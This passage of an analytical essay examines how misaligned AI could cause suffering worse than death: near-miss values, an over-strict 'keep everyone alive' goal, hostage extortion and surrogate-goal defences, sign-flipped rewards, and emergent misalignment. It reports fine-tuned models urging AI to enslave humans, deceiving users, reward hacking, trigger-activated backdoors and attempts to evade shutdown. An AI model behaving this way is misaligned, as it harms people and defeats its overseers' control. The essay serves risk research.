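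Christiano thinks more kinds of care would turn out well for humans than Soares suggests. In their exchange about kindness, he argued that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else. An AI that behaved the same way would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to avoid doing things people consider as bad as murder. Soares replied that people might approve of every step and still end up in a situation they would have rejected at the start. He also said the discussion had made him somewhat more inclined to expect an AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

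Christiano's argument is strongest where people know they are suffering. An AI that paid even slight attention to complaints would probably reunite people it had isolated, or remove a hated dictator. But people it had edited to be content would not complain. If AIs that care slightly about people are usually somewhat willing to listen to them, the most common failures should involve harm that nobody notices rather than misery.

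### Near misses

Tomasik makes a more pessimistic argument about AIs whose values are almost right. In an essay about near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering, he suggests that many such AIs could cause much more suffering than a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. An AI with nearly human goals has more reason than one with entirely alien goals to create a great many humanlike minds, and a mistake about what makes their lives good could affect them all.

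Tomasik's more realistic example is an AI whose makers ask it to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds are abnormal and suffer from severe depression, anxiety or other mental illness. The AI does not aim to cause suffering. Tomasik expects the suffering to be far less concentrated than if an error had reversed the AI's goal, but it would still be spread across the universe.

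Most of the victims would be new minds, but a near miss would probably also affect existing people. An AI whose goal was to have happy humans would probably keep existing people alive, and might alter their brains to fit its mistaken idea of happiness. It could also use them as templates, in which case an error about one person might affect billions of copies.

The AI might treat humans well and neglect other sentient beings. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) describes an AI that ignores unfamiliar minds that can't speak up for themselves, such as the animals in a simulation of history. It also describes one that maximizes happiness and accepts suffering while working toward it, because it values the eventual happiness so much more. The preserved humans could have excellent lives even if the future as a whole was an s-risk.

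People already cause harm by caring in the wrong way. Tomasik cites the tradition of releasing captive animals as an act of mercy, which has become a business in some places. Buddhist organizations ordered birds in bulk to set free, and hunters waited nearby to catch them again. Nobody would have trapped the birds for release if people had not cared about them. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals today nevertheless prevents more suffering than it causes, but thinks the balance might be different with a powerful AI.

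He expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as alignment research improves, as tax revenue does on the Laffer curve when the tax rate increases. Without any alignment research, he expects an AI with goals like the paperclip maximizer's, which has almost no chance of being a near miss. Perfect research would prevent a miss altogether.

One can make the curve more exact with two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's goals concern human welfare at all, and *q* the chance that such goals are right in every way that matters. The chance of a near miss is then

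*p*(1 − *q*).

If research raises *p* and *q* together from 0 to 1, the risk, *p*(1 − *q*), rises to a peak of one quarter when both equal one half, then falls back to zero. If *p* is already close to 1, the risk is roughly 1 − *q*, so every improvement in *q* reduces it.

The practical disagreement is therefore about *p*. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, MichaelStJules (2021) observed that an AI with no interest in consciousness might kill everyone without causing astronomical suffering, so preventing extinction could increase s-risks. One reply compared alignment to a dartboard where missing the board scores nothing, the bullseye scores very well, and some areas near the bullseye score terribly. The commenter thought developers would easily hit the board, because they all want an AI that understands and serves people, so better aim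 would help. MichaelStJules was not convinced, since a better-aligned AI might still create many more minds, and rivals could threaten the things it cared about.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably put *p* much lower, because they expect current training methods to produce goals with little connection to what developers intended. On their view, early improvements in alignment could raise the risk of a near miss. That would not make these improvements bad overall, since a good outcome might also require them.

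Tomasik has doubts about his own argument too. His curve covers only near misses, and an AI with alien goals could also cause suffering, for instance by simulating people in terrible pain because the results were useful. A near-miss AI might have learned enough from humans to avoid the worst agonies. It might also misunderstand what consciousness is and create far less of it than a well-aligned AI would. He says it isn't obvious which kind of AI would cause more suffering in total, and that he has no firm opinion.

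### An AI told to keep every human alive

An AI might acquire a goal like "keep every human alive" if its training rewarded it for preventing deaths, even though few people would give a superintelligence that goal as its only instruction. The goal sounds reasonable, and it would rule out extinction. The AI would understand that people also want freedom and happiness. As Tomasik says of such errors in general, the problem is whether the AI cares what people meant.

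The word "every" makes the goal extremely strict. Suppose the AI wants a 99 percent chance that none of eight billion people will die in the next thousand years. If *r* is each person's chance of dying in a given year, the expected number of deaths is

8 × 10^9 × 1,000 × *r*,

which has to be no more than about 0.01. That gives *r* ≈ 10^-15, or one death in about 800 trillion years of individual life. Even ten-year-olds in rich countries, who are at about the safest age there is, have a yearly risk of roughly one in 10,000. The AI would have to make people some 80 billion times safer than that.

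An AI whose only goal was to keep people alive would have to do more than cure disease and ageing. It would have to stop people from mountaineering, driving and probably using stairs, from refusing medical treatment, and from keeping anything they could use as a weapon. Its goal would also allow it to lock them up, lie to them, sedate them, and leave pain untreated if it did not endanger their lives. Whether they could have children would depend on the exact goal. If the AI tried to minimize deaths, it would prevent births, because each birth adds someone who might die. If it tried to maximize the number of people alive, it might force people to have as many children as possible.

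The AI's definition of survival also matters. If restoring someone from a brain record counts as keeping them alive, the AI can let people climb mountains and rebuild anyone who dies in a fall. People would have much more freedom, but even a fatal accident would not end a life they hated.

The makers might notice some of these problems in advance and amend the instruction. Each version in the table includes the conditions above it, and the middle column gives one easy way for the AI to comply.

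| Instruction | What the AI could do | What people would feel |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every human alive | Sedate everyone and maintain their bodies | Nothing |
| … and conscious | Confine everyone under constant medical care | Boredom, fear and any pain that is not dangerous |
| … and free of pain | Block pain signals in their brains | Boredom and fear |
| … and satisfied with life | Alter people until they are satisfied | Contentment that they never chose |
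| … and mentally unaltered | Give people what they want, as far as safety allows | Something like ordinary life, without risk or the option of dying |

The first correction makes the outcome much worse, because it makes an unconscious population, which does not suffer, conscious before the makers have said anything about how people should feel. Later corrections improve the outcome, so suffering rises and then falls, much as it does on Tomasik's curve.

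The AI lets no one die in any of these versions. A person in a state worse than death could ask for it to end, and the AI would have to refuse. Hospitals sometimes restrain patients to prevent suicide, but only for a limited time and because they expect that the crisis will probably pass. The AI would refuse whether or not there was any hope of recovery, and it would treat someone in a brief depression the same as someone who had thought about the decision for a thousand years.

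One remedy is to broaden what the AI counts as death. Greenblatt's definition includes unwanted changes that people would consider as bad as death. If the AI adopted this definition and extended it to people's living conditions, keeping someone in a state worse than death would count as failing to keep them alive. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* suggests something similar for AI design, which is to give death and fates worse than death a single label as events to avoid.

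If endless misery and death share a label, the AI has no reason to prefer either. If it had to choose, it might pick whichever used fewer resources. The makers could add a right to die, but the AI would then have to decide which requests were informed and sincere. An AI that still wanted as many people as possible to stay alive would have a motive to judge every request to be confused, or to talk people out of making one.

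## Humans kept as hostages or out of malice

In most of the cases so far, people would suffer as a side effect of the AI pursuing another goal. An AI could also hurt people on purpose, either to pressure someone who cares about them or because their suffering is itself one of its goals.

### Whom an AI could extort

A hostage is useful only if somebody else cares about them and has something to give up. An AI that had taken over the Earth and faced no rivals would have nobody to extort, because it could take whatever the humans still had. Hostages would be useful to it only if it were dealing with another powerful agent, such as an AI that served its makers, or aliens with some sympathy for humans. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt adds that the threat might come from another system that has the AI carry it out in return for something, or might be a hostile form of acausal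 trade. He expects such threats to lead to outcomes worse than death.

Humans are useful as hostages only if another agent cares about them, so if every powerful AI were indifferent to humans, none could use them against another. An AI that cared about humans would give its rivals a reason to hold humans hostage, which is partly why MichaelStJules doubted that better alignment always reduces s-risks.

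Brain records would make better hostages than living people for an AI attempting extortion. The AI could hide copies in many places, so no rescue would ever be complete. It could prove the records were real by sending the target a few, and it could run as many emulations as the threat required.

### When a threat pays

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give a small example of extortion. Alice tells Bob to leave the local market, or she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Suppose the market is worth $1,000 to her. Let *p* be the chance that Bob gives in, *g* what Alice gains if he does, and *c* what she spends carrying out the threat if he refuses. If she always carries out a threat that he refuses, threatening him is better than leaving him alone when

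*p* · *g* > (1 − *p*) · *c*, which gives *p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

With these numbers, *p* has to be above 100/1,100, or about 9.1 percent.

| Chance that Bob gives in | Alice's expected gain | Alice's expected cost | Does she threaten him? | Chance that the advertisements run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | $80 | Yes | 80% |
| 10% | $100 | $90 | Yes | 90% |
| 5% | $50 | $95 | No | 0% |

Refusing to give in lowers *p*, and once *p* is low enough, the threats stop. But lowering *p* too little can make things worse. If Bob goes from giving in 20 percent of the time to 10 percent, Alice still threatens him and carries out the threat more often.

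The threshold could be extremely low for an AI with hostages. Suppose it demands a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and hurting its captives would use up one star. The threat is then worth making if the target has even a one in a hundred billion chance of giving in, and no target could be sure of convincing the AI that the chance is lower than that. Retaliation changes the result much more than firmness does. If the target or its allies would respond by taking nine galaxies from the AI, *c* is nine times *g*, and the threat is worth making only if *p* is above 90 percent.

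Carrying out a threat after the target has refused gains the AI nothing, so the target might suspect a bluff. DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AIs may be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot, for example by handing a decision to a subordinate program whose instructions the other side can inspect. The target could use the same method to commit to refusing. The danger is that both sides commit before either sees what the other has done. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 percent of something, then discover that the demands are incompatible. Either could have promised to back down in that situation, but might have feared that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

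Even if Soares is right that a rational AI ignores threats, someone may still carry one out. A threatener that misjudges the target, or commits to the threat too early, may hurt its hostages even though this leaves both sides worse off.

How long the hostages would suffer depends on the kind of threat. An AI has little reason to hurt them while it is still negotiating, except to show that it can. If it threatens a single act, it has nothing left to bargain with after carrying it out, so it might prefer to threaten harm that continues until the target gives in. If the AI had bound itself to that threat and the target had bound itself never to give in, neither could end the harm, even if both wanted to. This is speculation, but it is the most plausible way for a hostage case to last very long.

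### Surrogate goals

One proposed remedy is to change what the threat is about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently came up with something similar.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives an example in which Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, the result is a useless platinum sphere, and Alice is still alive.

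Few people could change their goals like this, but a developer might build an AI with such a goal from the start. An AI that protected humans would then object to the sphere as strongly as to the suffering of captives. If *h* is the harm done to people when a rival carries out a threat, the expected harm from each threat falls from (1 − *p*)*h* to zero, while *p*, *g* and *c* stay the same. The rival loses nothing, so it has no reason to resist the change. The protecting AI still loses resources whenever it gives in.

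Baumann sets several conditions for this to work:

- The new goal must not get in the way of ordinary activity, so it should concern something that hardly ever happens.
- It must have nothing to do with the original goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate, Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her.
- The threatener must believe that the target really has the goal. Once Alice has changed, however, she has a reason to keep it secret, because spreading the news invites threats.
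- Threats should become neither more nor less attractive. If they become more attractive, there will be more extortion. If they become less attractive, the threatener might punish Alice for changing her goals, and the punishment would fall on what she originally cared about.

The last condition is hard to meet. A platinum sphere of that size weighs nearly 900 kilograms, so the difficulty of making one depends on the supply of platinum, while the difficulty of hurting people depends on other factors. The drawbacks of each threat also vary between threateners. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener that knows how much each threat would damage its reputation, when the target does not. If one rival would face retaliation for hurting people but not for making spheres, the surrogate goal makes extortion less risky for that rival. If the developers correct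 for this by making the AI care less about spheres, another rival that fears no retaliation will go back to threatening people.

DiGiovanni suggests making the surrogate slightly more attractive than the real target. If burning $99 puts as much pressure on Bob as spending $100 on hostile advertisements, Alice saves a dollar by threatening to burn money. The margin would have to be larger if she doubted that Bob really cared about the burning.

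Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the money-burning threat as often as it previously gave in to the ordinary one. They sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often the model gave in.

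Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, worked best, and a method with three separate queries came close. In the first query, the model checks for a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and in the third, it responds to the rewritten version without the original. This method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where money might burn, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuning.

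These results show that a model can learn the right pattern of behaviour when it only has to choose between giving in and refusing. They are weaker evidence about real bargaining, where the target could also negotiate, call for help or strike back. Oddly, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the researchers told them not to.

### Safe Pareto improvements

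Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement, which DiGiovanni defines as a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents do not have to agree on what would be fair.

Another kind changes what happens when bargaining fails. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One insists on half, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each then adds a clause to its strategy under which it will try to seize power without using a doomsday device if the other has a similar clause and they still cannot agree. Their demands stay the same, so they still fight, but less destructively. AIs that held hostages could similarly agree to leave the hostages out of any fight.

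Agents might still decline such a clause. Once failure is less terrible, each side may be tempted to demand more, much as people with good insurance sometimes take more risks. Even an AI that would keep its demand the same whether or not the other side joins might have set that demand higher because it expected the other side to join. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI asks for 60 percent but would have asked for 50 if it had known the other side would stay out. The two sides may also prefer different improvements, which would give them a new disagreement to bargain over.

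Humans could accidentally rule out these remedies. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed the humans who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for this case. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but thinks early commitments could prevent this.

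None of this helps against an AI that wants people to suffer. Such an AI would gain from carrying out its threat, so *c* would be negative, and the condition for making the threat would hold even if the target never gave in. The AI would also have no reason to make platinum spheres instead of causing suffering.

### Why most writers think malice is unlikely

Harlan Ellison's 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" strongly influenced the popular picture of a malicious AI. In the story, a military supercomputer has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive and tormented for 109 years because it hates its makers. Their state is worse than death, but their suffering totals 545 life-years, which is too little to count as an s-risk.

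Most writers on AI risk think an AI is unlikely to hate humans, and the standard argument that a misaligned AI could cause human extinction assumes only indifference. Yudkowsky, on Arbital, argues that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in ways that kill everyone. To bring about something worse than death, it would have to aim for the small set of outcomes that people dread most.

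Greenblatt considers the possibility that an AI could pick up an unintended preference about humans because they feature heavily in its training. He doubts that the preference would last, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive at the time. He estimates that after a takeover, active motives of all kinds would have an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 percent chance of causing extinction. These figures cover killing, or changes to people that amount to killing them, and he gives no separate figure for torment.

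Even a cruel AI would not necessarily preserve humans. If it simply valued suffering, it could probably design minds that suffered more than humans do while using fewer resources. The people alive today would matter much more to an AI with the narrower motive of revenge on those who had made or restrained it, as in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream."

However, even a small chance of malice could account for a large share of the expected suffering, so researchers have looked for ways it might arise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* says that if AIs end up misaligned, it would be better for them to be indifferent to humans than malicious.

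### A reversed sign

Developers often give an AI the goal of maximizing a number. If a programming error puts a minus sign in front of that number, the AI will try to minimize it instead. If the number counts happy people, its lowest possible value is zero, which the AI can reach by killing everyone. If it measures happiness minus suffering, it has no lowest value, and the AI would create as much suffering as it could. The error has a much worse result with the second goal because that goal describes human values more completely, counting suffering as well as happiness.

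An error of this kind occurred at OpenAI in 2019, when Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that human raters liked. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers would normally have expected gibberish, but the bug also affected a penalty that kept the model close to ordinary English, so the text remained fluent. The researchers had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that. They were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

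The incident shows that a sign error can produce competent bad behaviour instead of a broken program. Such an error would also be easy to notice, because anyone who read a few lines of the output could tell that something was wrong. The reversal would be dangerous only if it happened after testing or the AI hid it. Today's language models have no single number that represents their values and could change sign. Their dispositions are spread over billions of numbers, most with no obvious connection to good or bad.

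Reversing an AI's training reward does not by itself make human suffering its goal. GPT-2, when trained to produce text its raters would dislike, wrote obscenities, but nothing in that training rewarded making anyone suffer. The worst outcome would require reversing a goal that already captured human welfare quite accurately, and nobody knows how to build an AI with such a goal.

### Cruel traits learned from human text

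An AI might also learn cruelty from people, because language models train on human writing, which includes many descriptions of revenge and cruelty. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists traits that would make an AI more likely to cause an s-risk. Spite is a preference for frustrating what others want. Vengefulness is spite towards those the AI believes have wronged it. Punitiveness is a tendency to punish wrongdoers out of proportion to what they did. The Center's later agenda adds sadism.

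*What is malevolence?* reports that most dark traits correlate positively with one another in people. A language model may learn this correlation from its training text, so training it to show one bad trait may bring out others. The Center's researchers describe such a bundle of traits as a latent persona.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, several of which appear on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original model almost never gave such answers. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, malicious advice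 and attempts to deceive people.

The control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become broadly misaligned. In another version, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a certain trigger, and the resulting model seemed normal until the trigger appeared. In a later *Nature* article, Betley and colleagues reported that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as 50 percent of cases.

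Follow-up studies have produced the effect with much milder material:

| What the researchers trained the model on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations | Broad misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families |
| Over a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing poems | GPT-4.1 fantasized about becoming a dictator, told users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown |
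| Unpopular tastes in music and architecture | 15.9 percent misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 |

The cheating experiment, from *School of Reward Hacks* by Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025), is probably the most relevant to real training, because models do learn to cheat on tests when cheating earns a reward. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes the work on bad advice and adds that a very small change to a model's weights can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. It also distinguishes emergently misaligned models, which may still refuse a direct request for something harmful, from models that users have tricked into ignoring their rules.

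Two later results support the idea that fine-tuning brings out something the model already contains. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona" largely controlled the misalignment. Training on a few hundred harmless examples undid the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment varied greatly from question to question. They could partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

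Developers can reduce the effect by telling the model during training to behave badly, a technique called inoculation prompting. The bad behaviour then seems to follow from the instruction, so training is less likely to change the model's general character. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with examples that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction told the model to speak Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found that prompts resembling the training instruction could still bring out the unwanted trait. They largely prevented this by mixing in safe examples with ordinary prompts.

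Researchers know less about spite itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions unpublished experiments on whether training in constant-sum games makes a model spiteful. In such a game the players' scores always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A model that tries to raise its own score therefore earns the same reward as one that tries to lower its opponent's, and training favors neither. The two would behave differently only when both sides could gain.

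Taylor also asks whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. The answer matters for hostages too, because an AI that reliably refused to give in would discourage extortion, but if the same training taught it to punish disproportionately, it could cause the harm itself.

### From a chatbot's answers to a superintelligence

A fine-tuned chatbot that says AI should enslave humans may be repeating the kind of thing villains say in human writing, so the statement does not show that it wants to enslave anyone. Betley and colleagues stress that their models were inconsistent and often gave decent answers. If a model made a cruel choice one time in five, and each choice were independent, it would complete a plan of ten cruel steps about once in ten million attempts. Real choices are not independent, since a model that has begun to play a villain may keep doing so, but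 short answers to separate questions cannot show how long it would continue.

The experiments also don't measure sadism. The researchers usually have another language model grade the answers, and it can count a wish for power, dangerous advice or open cruelty as misaligned. The percentages combine all of these, even though an AI that wanted to rule people would have a reason to keep them alive and one that gave them dangerous advice would not.

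The experiments show that developers cannot yet predict how narrow training will change a model's character. Betley's team did not expect insecure code to have this effect, and few people would have guessed that a taste for unpopular music could do the same. The experiments also show that a model can pass ordinary tests but behave very differently after a trigger. Both findings are reasons not to be completely confident that a superintelligence would be merely indifferent.

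It is unclear how far these results apply to much more powerful systems. Taylor was fairly uncertain whether results from present models would transfer, and pointed out that nobody can stage a realistic conflict between powerful AIs to check. The Center concedes in its persona agenda that the theory of personas fits models trained to follow instructions better than models trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. The more a future AI learns by trial and error, the less its character may depend on characters in human text. That would make inherited cruelty less likely, though trial-and-error training could itself produce spite, as in constant-sum games.

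### Separation from hyperexistential risk

In a 2017 Arbital entry, Yudkowsky proposes a rule for AI design to guard against both extortion and reversed signs. He calls an AI a "hyperexistential risk" if it would bring about something worse than quickly killing everyone. Under his rule, an AI's design should be so far from the design of any such AI that no small error could turn one into the other.

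An AI that contained an exact description of human values would break the rule. If *V* measures how good the world is by those values, an AI that maximizes *V* differs from one that minimizes it by a single minus sign. The description would also help extortionists, because the most effective threat against the AI is to bring about the outcome with the lowest *V*.

Yudkowsky considers and rejects an easy fix. The developers could add a second term, *W*, that makes the AI regard some meaningless event as the worst possible outcome, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular long number written on it. If a cosmic ray then reversed the AI's goal, it would fill the universe with such papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Extortionists would threaten to print the number instead of hurting people, which makes *W* a surrogate goal.

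However, the AI could work out that nobody would print the number if the AI did not object to it, which would give it a reason to remove *W* from its successors. Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that would occasionally happen anyway, so that the AI could not prevent it by ceasing to care. The developers would then have to set the event's weight carefully, or the AI would neglect everything else to prevent it. Baumann is more optimistic and thinks the AI could also value keeping its modified goals, although he admits that it isn't clear how to build in such a commitment.

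Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the AI. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid every large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. It would therefore avoid terrible outcomes without needing a description of which were worst. Reversing its goal might still kill everyone, but would not direct the AI towards anything worse.

He does not ask developers to keep AI designs equally far from ordinary catastrophes, because he thinks that is impossible. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. Developers can only try to prevent the error. Outcomes worse than death are a much smaller set of possibilities, so it should be possible to stay well away from them.

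The proposal fits current AI badly. It assumes that developers choose what goes into an AI's goal, but a language model learns what people dread from its training text, before anyone gives it a task. Removing that knowledge would be difficult and would probably make the model worse at avoiding harm. Developers could still follow part of the rule by not training a model to rank the worst outcomes in detail. But Betley's experiments suggest that a few thousand examples of bad code can turn a helpful model malicious, so the distance Yudkowsky wanted between a helpful AI and a malicious one may already be quite small.

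## How people and animals experience lasting captivity and impairment

No AI has kept a human captive, so the only evidence about how it would feel comes from people and animals in partly similar conditions. Some people live for decades with almost total paralysis, and others spend years in prison camps or solitary cells. Zoo animals resemble preserved humans in that a more capable species decides where they live, what they eat and whether they breed.

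### Conditions people expect to be worse than death

As evidence for states worse than death, Sotala and Gloor cite a hospital survey that Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern published in 2016. Rubin's team interviewed 180 patients in Philadelphia with serious illnesses such as advanced cancer, heart failure and lung disease, and asked each to compare a list of conditions with death. Albert (2016) reports in *Worse than death?...Dependence* that over 60 percent rated incontinence, confinement to bed and reliance on a ventilator as equal to or worse than death. Fewer than 15 percent said this of using a wheelchair, being housebound or having constant moderate pain.

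These figures combine two answers, "worse than death" and "neither better nor worse", so they don't show how many patients thought they would be better off dead. Rubin herself advised against taking the answers literally, in CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?* Most of the patients were not in the conditions they were rating. When people think about one problem, such as incontinence, they tend to forget the rest of their lives, and they are poor at predicting how they would feel after living with it for a while.

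The answers also depend on how researchers describe the situation. *Does context matter?* compared how people valued the same health states with and without a scenario in which the person has three months to live and limited support. With the scenario, the share of health states that people rated worse than death rose from 12.2 to 24.6 percent in the United Kingdom, from 15.5 to 32.5 percent in Australia and from 5.3 to 14.7 percent in Ireland. Because the scenario changed both life expectancy and support, it is unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

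*Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* cites studies in which people, including physicians, considered a permanent vegetative state worse than death and a minimally conscious state even worse. If they meant this literally, they thought a little awareness was worse than none. But the article warns that people who call a state worse than death may not mean that a patient in it would rather die.

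### What locked-in patients report

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but cannot speak or move their limbs, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem. Most can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and use these movements to communicate. Healthy people tend to regard the condition as one of the worst imaginable.

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association for *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011). They asked each patient to rate their life on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period before the stroke. Of the 65 patients who gave complete answers, 47 (72 percent) rated their lives at zero or above. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18. Half of the 65 had been locked in for eight years or more.

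The happy majority might not be a majority of all patients. Between 28 and 89 percent of the association's members were happy, depending on whether those who didn't reply or left out answers were all unhappy or all happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely errors made the results look too good. The patients they had to exclude were in more pain than the rest, and many patients needed a carer's help to fill in the form, which would make it awkward to complain about the care. Only half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, but only four of the 59 patients who answered the question about euthanasia, which was illegal in France, wished for it.

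Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed patients from the same association for six years. Of the 30 who rated their lives at both the start and the end, 11 gave a higher rating the second time, 10 gave the same rating and 9 gave a lower one. Those 30 were only about 15 percent of the 197 people the team had originally written to. Patients who relied on a yes-or-no code were less satisfied than those with richer ways of communicating.

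Other researchers have used eye-tracking cameras, which let patients answer without a carer. For *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019), Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues visited 19 people in Poland who were locked in by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the motor neurons. On Bruno's scale, 11 rated their lives above zero and eight below. About a quarter had clinically significant depression.

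All 17 of the Polish patients who used invasive ventilation said they would choose it again, although doctors had started it in an emergency for 12 of them, seven of whom had received no information beforehand. This is one of the few studies of people whose lives others had prolonged without asking them. Generalizing from it is risky because the patients all had a carer living with them, usually a husband or wife. Polish law also gave them no way to stop the ventilation, so they had good reason to come to terms with it.

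Measured quality of life in locked-in patients can depend heavily on the questionnaire. *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (Aust, Linse and colleagues, 2022) covers 15 German patients and their partners. The patients rated their overall quality of life at a median of 4 out of 10. On a second questionnaire, they chose the five areas of life that mattered most to them and rated their satisfaction with each, and the median score was 66 out of 100. Many chose family and were very satisfied with it. Their partners scored about the same on both measures.

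Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that most reported reasonable well-being. They say that 27 to 68 percent of patients had thought of suicide or euthanasia, but the upper figure seems to be a mistake, since 68 percent of the patients in Bruno's study had never thought of suicide. The highest share in the studies they list is 53 percent, for patients who had considered euthanasia.

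Others cannot always see when these patients are suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients said they were in pain, and most of those 25 had not told the clinical staff.

Patients who have lost even their eye movements have no ordinary way to tell others how they feel. In 2017 a team including Niels Birbaumer claimed to have read yes-or-no answers from the brains of four such patients, and PLOS reported on its blog that their answers about quality of life were overwhelmingly positive. An *Expression of Concern* (2019) then disclosed that a university inquiry had recommended withdrawing the paper, alleging that the researchers had selected their data. The journal published its *Retraction* (2019) that December. Wyss Center's *Completely locked in man uses brain computer interface to communicate* describes a later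 case in which one man communicated through a brain implant, but a single case is little evidence of how other patients feel.

### How much of the adaptation is real

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people and found that over half of those with serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent, although outsiders would expect it to be poor. In 1999 they named this pattern the "disability paradox".

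A Swedish study in Yoshiki's review used EQ-5D, a questionnaire that converts answers about mobility, pain and other problems into a score. Three of the four locked-in patients with a score were below zero, which the scale defines as worse than death. The scoring generally uses values that members of the public have given to each combination of problems, so it reflects what other people think of a life like the patients' rather than what the patients think of it.

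Hedonic adaptation, the partial return of a person's mood towards its earlier level after a lasting change, could explain part of the paradox. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed in 1971 that people get used to new circumstances. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* recounts their comparison of this process to how people stop noticing a smell. Under their theory, called the "hedonic treadmill", neither good nor bad events would have a lasting effect on happiness.

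Brickman's best-known study, from 1978, is weaker evidence of recovery than its reputation suggests. It compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 lottery winners and 22 neighbours. The accident victims were happier than many readers expected but clearly less happy than the neighbours, rating their present happiness at an average of 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.82. Brickman measured each person only once, so he could not tell how far anyone had recovered.

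Studies that follow the same people for years give a better answer. Two national panels, one German and one British, contained 679 and 272 people who became disabled while researchers were surveying them. Their happiness fell by a moderate to large amount and then recovered little over the next five to seven years. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, who also used British data, estimated that people recover about 30 to 50 percent of the loss, depending on how severe the disability is. If happiness first falls by *D* and people recover a share *a* of the fall, the lasting loss is

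(1 − *a*)*D*,

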